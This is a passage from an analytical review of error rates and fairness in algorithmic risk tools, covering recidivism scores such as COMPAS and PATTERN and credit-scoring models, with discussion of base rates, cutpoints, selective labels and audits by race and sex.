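The experiments assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, as Dablain and colleagues state. Their method reduced the gap between men and women on COMPAS from 20 points to 2.5, but this gap was measured against recorded reoffending, which also depends on policing. In lending, synthetic borrowers based on approved applicants cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

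Most of the experiments also test a classifier on people from the same source and period as its training data. Musayev split his data at random, and Lammers and colleagues created their data streams by shuffling old census records because they found no suitable data that changed over time. A threshold tuned on such data may be wrong for later defendants or borrowers.

Experiments on COMPAS data usually train a new classifier on defendants' records, so they show how that classifier behaves, not how the commercial score does. They also count every flag as a decision, but a judge can release a defendant whom the tool flags or jail one it does not. Closing the gap in flags between groups might therefore leave the gap in jailing unchanged.

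## Error rates observed in recidivism tools

Audits of recidivism tools compare people's scores with arrest records from the following years. The most detailed public figures are for two American tools. COMPAS scored defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and judges elsewhere have used it at sentencing, as in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. PATTERN scores people in federal prison and affects how early they can leave.

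### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, using official records and a questionnaire of more than 130 items. ProPublica obtained the scores of people screened in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. Its reporters matched names and birth dates to criminal, jail and prison records up to the end of March 2016 to build a two-year file of 7,214 people. They treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as predictions of recidivism, and counted any new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years as recidivism.

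*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), a companion article on methods, reports that the score correctly predicted recidivism 61% of the time. This figure is the positive predictive value: of the 3,317 people flagged, 2,035 reoffended. Overall accuracy was 65%. For violent recidivism, only 20% of those flagged reoffended violently.

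Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was not biased because its flags were about equally predictive for both groups. In the same data, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were recorded as reoffending, and overall accuracy was also similar. Given recorded recidivism rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, Chouldechova's identity implies that flags this similar in predictive value will have unequal error rates.

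### What the data error changed

ProPublica and Northpointe used the same data file, which Barenstein later found wrongly included 998 recidivists. Removing them changes Northpointe's figures much more than ProPublica's.

| | Black, original file | Black, corrected | White, original file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
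| Unflagged people with a new arrest | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates don't change, and the false negative rates barely do, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the recidivists removed and 63% of those who remained. Northpointe's claim of similar predictive values becomes a little weaker, since the gap between them grows from 4 points to 6. Flags are still more often right for Black defendants.

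With the corrected figures, Chouldechova's identity splits the ratio of the two false positive rates, 1.9, into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.76. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it flagged a larger share of Black recidivists than of white recidivists, and this contributes 1.38. The higher predictive value for Black defendants lowers the ratio by a factor of 0.79. This split is only arithmetic, and the first two factors can have the same cause, because a group with more high scores will usually have both a higher base rate and a higher true positive rate.

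Other flaws in the data are harder to correct. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75% had been matched to the wrong records. It also dropped 756 people from the two-year files for no apparent reason. Barenstein could not tell whether the records covered people who had left Florida or died.

### How long the gap takes to appear

Recording only whether people are arrested within two years leaves out when they are arrested. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 of the Broward defendants for up to 39 months after their first release. They used survival analysis, which can include people observed for different lengths of time and so doesn't need the two-year cut-off that ProPublica misapplied.

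Within each COMPAS risk category, the analysis compared the number of Black and white defendants arrested by each date with the number expected if race made no difference. It then shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

In the low-risk category, Black defendants were arrested sooner and more often than white defendants, and the difference became statistically detectable after 270 days. By the end of the study, police had arrested 492 of 2,179 Black defendants (23%) and 409 of 2,362 white defendants (17%). The gap remained when Han and colleagues compared people with the same score out of ten. After they adjusted for recorded personal characteristics and charges, the arrest rate was still about 25% higher for Black defendants.

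The tests detected no difference in the medium- and high-risk categories, but the high-risk category had only 396 white defendants, so they could easily have missed a small gap. The nine-month figure also depends on sample size, because it marks when the evidence became strong enough to show a gap that may have begun earlier.

A low score therefore understated the rearrest risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants. This is compatible with ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, because the two comparisons use different denominators. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap, and they also mention differences in enforcement. The data cannot separate these explanations.

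### How PATTERN scores prisoners

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners and test it every year. The resulting tool, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), scores men and women separately. Each person gets one score for any recidivism and another for violent recidivism, so PATTERN uses four scales to assign points.

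Age and criminal history add the most points. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal history adds 40, while completing more than ten programmes in prison subtracts 12. Medium risk starts at 40 points. A 25-year-old man with almost no criminal history and zero points on everything else scores 35, which is low risk. A slightly longer record would add 8 points and make him medium risk.

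The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. The Bureau of Prisons did not yet use PATTERN, so the researchers calculated the scores from old records, and the scores could not have influenced prisoners' treatment or release dates. General recidivism meant any return to federal custody or any arrest within three years, apart from most traffic offences. Violent recidivism meant an arrest for a violent act.

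PATTERN has four risk levels, which the Bureau also combines into two groups. In the next table, people rated medium or high risk count as flagged.

| Scale | Base rate | AUC | Share flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 46.8% | 0.775 | 48.0% | 30% | 29% | 68% |
| Women, general | 31.4% | 0.776 | 18.8% | 64% | 11% | 61% |
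| Men, violent | 18.9% | 0.770 | 45.6% | 22% | 38% | 32% |
| Women, violent | 5.5% | 0.745 | 7.5% | 76% | 7% | 18% |

PATTERN's violence scales for men and women rank people about equally well, but their errors are very different. Out of every 1,000 men released, PATTERN flags 456, of whom 147 are later arrested for violence. Out of every 1,000 women released, it flags 75, of whom 13 are later arrested for violence.

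### Base rates or cutpoints?

Violent recidivism is much rarer among women, but this imbalance alone doesn't determine the 76% false negative rate. The rate also depends on the choice of *cutpoint*, the score at which a risk level begins. The review's appendix gives the outcomes at each level, so readers can recalculate the error rates for other cutpoints.

| Levels flagged | Men missed | Men wrongly flagged | Men's flags that are right | Women missed | Women wrongly flagged | Women's flags that are right |
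|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | 1% | 81% | 22% | 16% | 51% | 9% |
| Medium and high (current rule) | 22% | 38% | 32% | 76% | 7% | 18% |
| High only | 41% | 22% | 39% | 96% | 1% | 21% |

Flagging low-risk women as well would cut the share of violent recidivists missed from 76% to 16%, but it would also flag half of the women who do not reoffend violently.

A fairer comparison uses the same false positive rate for both sexes. If the Bureau flagged every medium- and high-risk woman and a random 70% of low-risk women, it would wrongly flag 38% of women, the same as for men, and miss about 34% of female violent recidivists. Flagging the highest scorers among the low-risk women, instead of a random 70%, should reduce the misses further. The cutpoints therefore account for at least 42 points of the 54-point gap in miss rates between the sexes. The rest could arise because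 the scale ranks women slightly less accurately.

The base rate has a more direct effect on predictive value. If the error rates for women were the same as for men, only 11% of flags for women would be correct, compared with 32% for men, because women have a lower base rate. The stricter cutpoint for women raises their figure to 18%.

The low base rate among women also helps explain why the cutpoint produces so many misses. Of those rated medium, 21% of men and 17% of women were later arrested for violence, so the rating means a broadly similar risk for both sexes. Few women have a risk that high, so if a medium rating is supposed to mean roughly the same risk for everyone, most women who are later arrested for violence will fall below the cutpoint. The Bureau could identify more of them only by letting the rating mean a lower risk for women.

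Small numbers make some estimates more uncertain. The sample contained 6,655 men with a violent arrest but only 285 women, of whom 28 were Native American and one was Asian. For Native American women, the violence scale had an AUC of 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.73, the lower end of which is barely better than guessing.

### Race and ethnicity in PATTERN

The errors also differ by race. These figures are for men on the general scale:

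| Group | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value | Recidivism compared with white men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

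The last column comes from a regression that predicts recidivism from both score and race. A negative gap means PATTERN overpredicts a group's risk relative to white men. The National Institute of Justice calls this differential prediction and describes it as its main concern about the tool.

Overprediction makes PATTERN's racial gap in false positive rates different from the one in COMPAS. PATTERN's false positive rate for Black men is 2.1 times that for white men. Under Chouldechova's identity, this ratio is the product of three factors: 1.32 from base rates, 1.23 from true positive rates and 1.32 from predictive values. The last factor widens the gap in PATTERN because flags are right less often for Black men, whereas it narrowed the gap in COMPAS, where flags were right more often for Black defendants. Different base rates alone do not require PATTERN's predictive value to be lower for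 Black men.

Two other comparisons also suggest a cause besides base rates. Hispanic and white men had nearly the same recidivism rate, yet PATTERN wrongly flagged 23% of Hispanic men and 19% of white men. Black women had a lower recidivism rate than white women (27% against 34%), which on its own would tend to lower their false positive rate, but that rate was slightly higher (13% against 11%). At the same score, the recidivism rate was 7.9 percentage points lower for Black women than for white women, and 4.4 points lower for Hispanic women. It was 9.9 points lower for Asian women, but that estimate is based on 96 people and just misses statistical significance.

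PATTERN underestimated the risk of recidivism for Native American men relative to white men. More than half of the Native American men it rated minimum or low risk recidivated, compared with about a quarter of white men with those ratings.

On the men's violence scale, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a violent arrest, so the scale underpredicted their risk. Its false positive rate was still higher for Black men, at 47% compared with 29% for white men. Only the general scale overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's, although false positive rates alone would suggest that both men's scales did.

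PATTERN's general scales overpredicted recidivism for Black men and women by more than they had in the previous year's review. Changes to the cutpoints in 2022 had reduced the tool's racial impact, but moving a cutpoint cannot fix differential prediction, because people of different races with the same score still have different risks.

### What a higher risk level costs

Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, which can bring forward their move to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. They earn 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violence scale and their risk hasn't risen over two consecutive assessments. Over a year, that is about 180 days of credit instead of 120. Among people released in 2019, 52% of men and 20% of women would not have met the risk-level requirement. Many offences disqualify a person from earning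 credits, and 57% of the men and 88% of the women were eligible.

The loss can exceed 60 days a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Federal Prisons* (January 2026) that people at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the Bureau applies any of their credits. Someone wrongly rated medium or high risk may therefore earn credits that never shorten their time in prison.

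GAO also found that the Bureau completed the first risk assessment within its 28-day limit for only about 75% of 57,902 people who entered prison between June 2022 and March 2024. A late assessment can postpone the higher earning rate, because a prisoner needs consecutive low ratings to qualify.

Version 1.3 of PATTERN, which the 2024 review tested, was still the latest when GAO reported. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), issued in May, keeps PATTERN as the risk assessment. Staff recalculate the score at regular reviews, and it usually changes because of a prisoner's age, completed programmes or misconduct. The conviction and criminal history still count towards the score no matter how many programmes a person completes.

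### Why flags for rare violence are usually wrong

Courts also use risk tools to decide whom to detain before trial, where violent rearrest is even rarer. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) gives the usual rate as 2% to 5% and asks how good a tool would have to be for half of its flags to be correct.

The answer depends on the flag's *likelihood ratio*, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If the base rate is p, a positive predictive value of at least α requires

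TPR / FPR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − p) / p].

When α is one half, the first factor is 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least the odds against the event. At a 3% base rate, those odds are 97 to 3, so the minimum is about 32. The minimum is 19 at a 5% base rate and 99 at 1%. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6. PATTERN's violence scales fall in this range, at 2.0 for men and 3.7 for women.

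With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a 3% base rate, 11% of flags are correct. A court that detained everyone flagged would hold about nine people for each violent offence it prevented, assuming detention prevents the offence. Pollanen proposes printing these figures on the risk reports that judges see. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help, because it leaves people in the same order, so each possible cut-off keeps its likelihood ratio.

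A stricter threshold would usually raise the likelihood ratio, but it would flag far fewer of the people who go on to be arrested for violence. In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, if the AUC is 0.77, about the same as for PATTERN's violence scale for men, a threshold strict enough to reach a ratio of 32 would flag only about 0.6% of these people.

The 50% standard is a choice, which Pollanen presents as an analogy with "more likely than not" rather than as a legal requirement. Under the eight-to-one weighting of errors described earlier, the standard would be about 11%.

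Another objection is that the base rate comes from people whom judges released. If judges detained the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants would be higher. A higher base rate lowers the required ratio and so weakens the conclusion, although Pollanen says this selection makes the analysis conservative. But the effect is probably too small to matter, since the required ratio would be about 16 even if the true base rate were 6%.

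Pollanen estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS's high-risk violence label, but the estimate comes from a flawed file of 4,743 people. Barenstein points out that the file leaves out everyone arrested for a non-violent offence, who should count as negatives. These people probably had higher scores than those with no arrest, so including them would raise the false positive rate and lower the likelihood ratio, which would strengthen Pollanen's point.

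### A model of unequal policing

Pollanen also shows how heavier policing could make a tool less precise for one group, even if both groups offend at the same rate. The model classifier counts yes-or-no markers, such as a prior arrest or a missed court date, and flags anyone with enough of them. It makes four assumptions:

- The two groups have the same base rate of violence.
- People who will commit violence have each marker equally often in both groups.
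- People who won't commit violence have each marker more often in the heavily policed group.
- Within each class and group, one marker says nothing about another.

More non-violent people in the heavily policed group then reach the threshold, while the true positive rate stays equal across the groups. The heavily policed group therefore has a lower likelihood ratio and a lower positive predictive value. The ratio between the groups' false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers of this kind.

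In a numerical example with ten markers, Pollanen relaxes the last assumption by letting the markers be moderately correlated. The base rate is 3% in both groups.

| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-violent person has a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 11% |

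The size of the gap depends on the invented numbers. If violent people in the more policed group also had more markers, that group's true positive rate would rise to about 72%, and the predictive values would differ by a factor of about five instead of six.

Pollanen illustrates the model with the COMPAS data, in which Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and a false positive rate for violence 2.9 times as high. These figures are consistent with the model, but any cause of a difference in risk factors, including a real difference in offending, could produce the same pattern. Pollanen does not claim that policing caused it.

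### Rearrest is not reoffending

The model assumes that the outcome is recorded correctly. Real audits use arrests, which miss unsolved offences and include some people who committed no offence. PATTERN's general outcome also includes returns to federal custody.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend. In both groups, a classifier flags 70% of the reoffenders and 20% of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. Police arrest half the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B, whether or not the classifier flagged them, and never arrest anyone who did not reoffend.

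| | Actual reoffending, both groups | Arrests, group A | Arrests, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 32.5% | 27.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |

An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the classifier treats the groups differently. The classifier would appear to underestimate risk in the heavily policed group B compared with A, because more of the people it flags in B are later arrested.

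Policing can thus distort an audit in two opposite ways. More arrests after release make a tool seem to underpredict a group's risk. More arrests before the assessment add points for criminal history and can make the tool overpredict that risk. PATTERN's violence scale for men appears to underpredict risk for Black men relative to white men, while its general scale for men appears to overpredict it. In the lowest category of criminal history were 12% of Black men, compared with 33% of white men. But real differences in behaviour could produce the same results, and researchers cannot use arrest records to distinguish those differences from the effects of policing.

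Researchers who want to compare a tool's predictions with actual offending have to make assumptions about that offending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) trained models on later arrests in 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, but had to simulate actual offending to test the models against it.

The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction. The National Institute of Justice hopes this measure might reduce some of the differential prediction. It would exclude many arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but convictions still depend on whom police arrest and whom prosecutors charge.

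The assessment can also change the outcome it predicts. Barenstein cites Cowgill's finding that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores in bail decisions, and that longer detention before trial affects later recidivism. Some arrests that seem to confirm a high score could therefore result from it.

### When a new generation is arrested less

Even a well-calibrated tool can become inaccurate as arrest rates change. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s.

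The models were well calibrated for the older cohort but overpredicted arrests in the younger one. A logistic regression with classic risk factors, such as sex, family poverty and self-control, overpredicted risk by 89%, and a model that could use 35 features overpredicted it by 56%. Both models overpredicted in each of the three racial and ethnic groups. Adding arrests at ages 17 and 18 as a predictor reduced the overprediction but didn't eliminate it.

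Arrests had fallen sharply in Chicago, so part of the error came from a lower base rate. But the first model's AUC also fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and some risk factors changed in importance. Growing up with a single caregiver, for example, was a much stronger predictor in the younger cohort. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds, which could have corrected pure label shift, would therefore not have been enough. On average, only 53% of the younger people whom an old model placed in the top quarter of risk were also placed there by a model trained on their own cohort.

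According to earlier research on the same data, less offending and less policing seem to have contributed about equally to the fall in arrests. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had already warned in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* that tools trained on one cohort might be poorly calibrated for the next.

The Chicago sample represents the general population, so the error could be larger or smaller among people already in court or prison. A tool built while arrests were low would instead underpredict if arrests rose again. Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools frequently. New York City's tool for predicting missed court dates was not updated from 2003 to 2020.

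### Imbalance in the training data

Auditors can use outcome records to measure how common recidivism is in each group, but not to determine whether the tool's training data had too few cases from a group. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot count its training cases or retrain it on a more balanced set.

Group size may explain only part of PATTERN's results. Native American and Asian men made up 4% and 2% of the men released in 2019, and their risks differed most from those of white men with the same scores. That could happen if the larger groups largely determined PATTERN's points. But Black men were the largest group, at 42%, and PATTERN still overpredicted their general recidivism. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving each group equal weight in the original training data, recalculating the points, and checking whether the gaps shrink for people released later.

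## Error rates observed in lending

Lenders' errors are hard to measure mainly because lenders have no repayment record for the applicants they turned down. PATTERN's evaluators, by contrast, could look up later arrests for everyone in their sample, whatever score the tool gave.

### From a default model to a denial

Lenders use a model fitted to earlier borrowers to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, often within about two years. Many of the applicant details it uses come from a credit report. The lender approves people whose risk is low enough for the loan to be profitable, and may charge riskier borrowers more. Some lenders automate the whole decision, while others combine the model's estimate with further checks.

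Default is usually the rare class. Lending is profitable only if most borrowers repay, and lenders have already turned away many of the applicants most likely to default. In most of the datasets discussed below, between 4% and 22% of borrowers defaulted.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 100 would default, and in B, 200 would. In both groups, the model flags 60% of those who would default and 10% of those who would repay, and the lender denies everyone flagged.

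| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Denied | 150 (15%) | 200 (20%) |
| Denied, but would have repaid | 90 (60% of denials) | 80 (40% of denials) |
| Approved | 850 | 800 |
| Approved, then default | 40 (4.7% of approvals) | 80 (10% of approvals) |

The model satisfies equalized odds, so an applicant who would repay has a 10% chance of denial in either group. The lender still denies applicants in group B more often, because more of them would default. A larger share of denials are mistakes in group A, where fewer applicants would default.

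### Outcomes that lenders never see

The lender in the example sees only the last two rows of the table and the number of denials. It records default rates of 4.7% and 10%, about half the true rates among applicants. It cannot tell the 170 people it wrongly denied from the 180 it rightly denied. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because the lending decision determines which outcomes are recorded.

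Suppose the lender now tests a replacement model that would make the same decisions as the old one. The test data covers only past borrowers, all of whom the old model approved, so the replacement flags none of them and its measured false positive rate is zero. In use, it would again deny 170 people who would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants mismeasure both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for all applicants.

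Retraining on the approved borrowers can make the problem permanent. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of person, and everyone accepted has the same outcome. The new training data then contain nothing that could correct the model's errors on everyone else.

The share of applicants whose repayment outcomes are missing can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012. The platform rejected 337,277 of them, or 86%, and 8,644 of the 53,367 loans it issued ended in default. If all applicants had received loans, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89%, if every one had defaulted. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the rejected applicants, whose recorded features are not fully comparable with those of borrowers.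 For example, the files give the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for issued loans they can give a smaller amount set by the lender.

### Attempts to recover the missing outcomes

Lenders try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, using a family of methods called *reject inference*. The simplest version applies the existing model to rejected applicants, treats its predictions as outcomes and fits the model again. This adds no information. If the lender has always refused people without a credit history, the first model's predictions for them are based only on people who have one, and the lender then trains the second model on those predictions as if they were observed outcomes.

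*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, ran a related check by scoring 264 rejected applicants with a model built on approved ones. It concluded that the results strengthened confidence in using the model for new kinds of applicants. But nobody knew whether these applicants would have repaid, so the check could show at most that the model's scores were consistent with the earlier rejections.

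More elaborate methods model how the lender's decision depended on the risk of default. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such analysis of a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. Its author, who also worked on the original analysis, argues that the data do not identify what the method is supposed to correct, because different assumptions about the rejected applicants can fit the bank's records equally well. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the true positive rate, collapses.

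How rejected applicants handle their other debts is better evidence. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, followed US mortgage applicants and checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. This measure was available for nearly all rejected applicants and was closely related to mortgage default among approved applicants. Still, someone who keeps up with car payments might not manage a mortgage, and the method works worst for people with few other loans.

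The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants who would otherwise be denied. If the lender in the example approved a tenth of them, it would lend to 15 more people in A and 20 more in B, of whom about 17 would repay and 18 would default. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, as in an earlier illustration, the experiment would reduce the lender's profit by about 11%. Samples this small would also leave the estimated share of wrongful denials uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. A lender with 100 times as many applicants could reduce that uncertainty to about 2 points for the same proportion of its profit.

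Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators examine whether banks serve their local communities, and banks approve more mortgages shortly before an exam. Blattner and Nelson used this increase as a natural experiment to see how people who would normally fall just short of approval repay their loans. The extra loans provide much less evidence about applicants far below the usual standard.

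### One cut-off for every credit score

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* examined 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. The outcome was default on any account in the next 18 to 24 months, so it does not depend on a single lender's approvals, though it exists only for people with credit accounts.

Lenders commonly require a score of at least 620 for their better rates. Borrowers with that score have an 18% risk of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% risk of defaulting on any particular new loan. The analysis treats 18% as the point where lending stops being profitable, so lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as denying someone who would repay. It then compares profits under different rules.

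| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off, Black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Default rates differed by race in these data, and the scores separated defaulters from non-defaulters more accurately among white people than in the other groups. Both differences contribute to the gap in wrongful denials, but the analysis does not measure how much each contributes. The profit figures depend on the assumed break-even point and do not come from a lender's accounts.

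The paper argues for the third rule partly because of the incentives it creates. When a score predicts poorly for a small group, a lender using a single cut-off can ignore the problem, even though it harms the group's creditworthy members. Under the third rule, the lender has to approve more people from that group, including more who will default, to reach the required rate, so it gains from predicting the group's risk better.

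### Thin credit reports

Blattner and Nelson studied why credit scores are less accurate for some groups. They linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and demographic records and tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for those with higher incomes.

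Group-size imbalance was one possible cause of the gap, since minority applicants made up only 23% of the 364,979 people on whom Blattner and Nelson trained their own models. They gave the smaller groups more weight in training and, separately, fitted a different model for each group. Neither change affected the gap much, whether they used logistic regression or more flexible methods.

Minority and low-income applicants more often had short credit histories, few kinds of loan or past defaults, and these differences accounted for roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, possibly because some lenders do not report missed payments to the credit bureaus or because minority and low-income applicants face less predictable financial shocks. Most of the gap therefore looks like what Chen, Johansson and Sontag call noise, which more cases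 with the same features would not remove.

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage approvals and simulated equally precise scores for everyone. The gap in approval rates shrank by about half. Differences the simulation left unchanged, including those in actual default risk, would account for the rest. The estimate relies on assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution, but the model's gaps in accuracy, 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income ones, were close to those in the raw data.

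Being refused a loan can also keep a person's credit report thin. They have fewer loans on record when they next apply than if they had been approved, so their score remains less informative.

More powerful algorithms might help some groups more than others. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. This may be partly because a flexible model can use combinations of other features as a proxy for race, but Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the model capturing more complicated relationships between those features and default. Their study concerns who gains from a new model, so it does not explain the gaps that existed before the switch.

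### How uncertainty leads to wrongful denials

Wrongful denials can be more common in one group even when the score is equally informative for everyone and perfectly calibrated. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows how uncertainty and a difference in average repayment between groups produce this disparity.

In Reich's model, each applicant has an ability to repay, and anyone whose ability is above zero would repay. The lender cannot observe ability, so it uses the best estimate that the applicant's financial data allow. The estimate captures a share γ of the variation in ability within the group. For a person with ability a in a group with average ability μ, the expected score is

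γa + (1 − γ)μ.

Uncertainty therefore pulls people's scores towards their group's average, even if the lender never sees which group they belong to. If γ is one half and the group averages are 0 and −1, two people with an ability of 1, one from each group, have expected scores of 0.5 and 0.

The next table shows the share of creditworthy applicants denied, calculated from the values in Reich's illustration. The lenient lender approves applicants who score above −1, and the strict lender approves those who score above 1. Better information raises γ from 0.5 to 0.8.

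| Group | Lenient lender | Strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average ability | 2.5% | 71% |
| Lower average ability | 12% | 91% |
| Lower average ability, better information | 2% | 77% |

Perfect prediction would remove the gap, and so would equal average ability if the scores were equally informative.

Reich also proves a result that does not depend on this model. Suppose a lender makes some mistakes of each kind in both groups, and creditworthy people in the lower-repayment group are at least as likely to be approved as those in the other group. Then either the lower-repayment group has a larger share of the approvals than of the people who would repay, or the lender's decisions are more reliable for that group, or both. The opening example meets the first condition, because group B has 47.1% of the people who would repay and 48.5% of the approvals.

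A lender can meet the first condition by lowering its standard for one group, which Reich calls affirmative action. As an alternative, she proposes "affirmative information," which means collecting more data on the lower-repayment group to identify more of its creditworthy members.

Reich used a US Census survey that asked people whether they had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills. About 93% of people educated beyond high school had paid, compared with 89% of the others. When applicants were scored on assets, debt and income, a smaller share of the people who had paid were approved in the less-educated group than in the more-educated group, at every cut-off. She then rebuilt the less-educated group's scores from a much larger set of survey answers, which lowered their mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092.

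At many cut-offs, affirmative information raised the approval rate among less-educated people who repaid, though by less than affirmative action, which lowers the cut-off for that group. When Reich let the simulated lender choose new cut-offs to maximise profit, however, affirmative information usually gave the less-educated group more approvals than affirmative action did. It also left approvals in the better-educated group almost unchanged, while affirmative action reduced them.

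The survey recorded outcomes for everyone, which avoids selective labels, but it measured whether people paid their bills, not whether they repaid a loan. The extra data covered food security and participation in social programmes, which a lender might find hard to collect. Reich also warns that better information can be less effective when cut-offs are far below the average, because spreading out the scores then pushes more people below the cut-off. If the noise that Blattner and Nelson found comes partly from less predictable lives, some of it will remain however much data a lender collects.

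### An audit with a lender's own variables

Researchers rarely see the inputs to a lender's model. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained every variable that a large US online platform used to assess risk, along with repayments on 79,251 three-year loans it made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or sex.

Coots and colleagues compared annual returns on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk accurately and asks for no extra return on riskier loans, the returns should be similar. Returns were 7.7% for Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers therefore paid less than the other three groups, and men paid less than women.

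A willingness to accept lower returns from safer groups probably does not explain the gaps in returns, because Black borrowers and men defaulted more often and the platform's own target returns for them were higher. A simulation in which every applicant accepted the first offer produced similar gaps, so differences in how people shop for loans probably do not explain the gaps either.

The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables. The substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's own score had the same errors. Coots and colleagues mention unequal access to help from family and friends as one possible cause. Another is random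 error, which Blattner and Nelson's simulations show can by itself make a score miscalibrated when groups differ in their underlying risk.

These results may seem to contradict the finding that creditworthy Black people are more likely to be denied. But a score can understate a group's average risk and still reject more of its members who would repay. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race and sex in the model would correct the miscalibration and lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points. It would raise the rate for women by 1.5 points. The model's AUC was only 0.67, so many of the Black applicants who lost approval would probably have repaid. Better calibration would then mean more wrongful denials for them. (US fair-lending law does not allow lenders to use such a model.)

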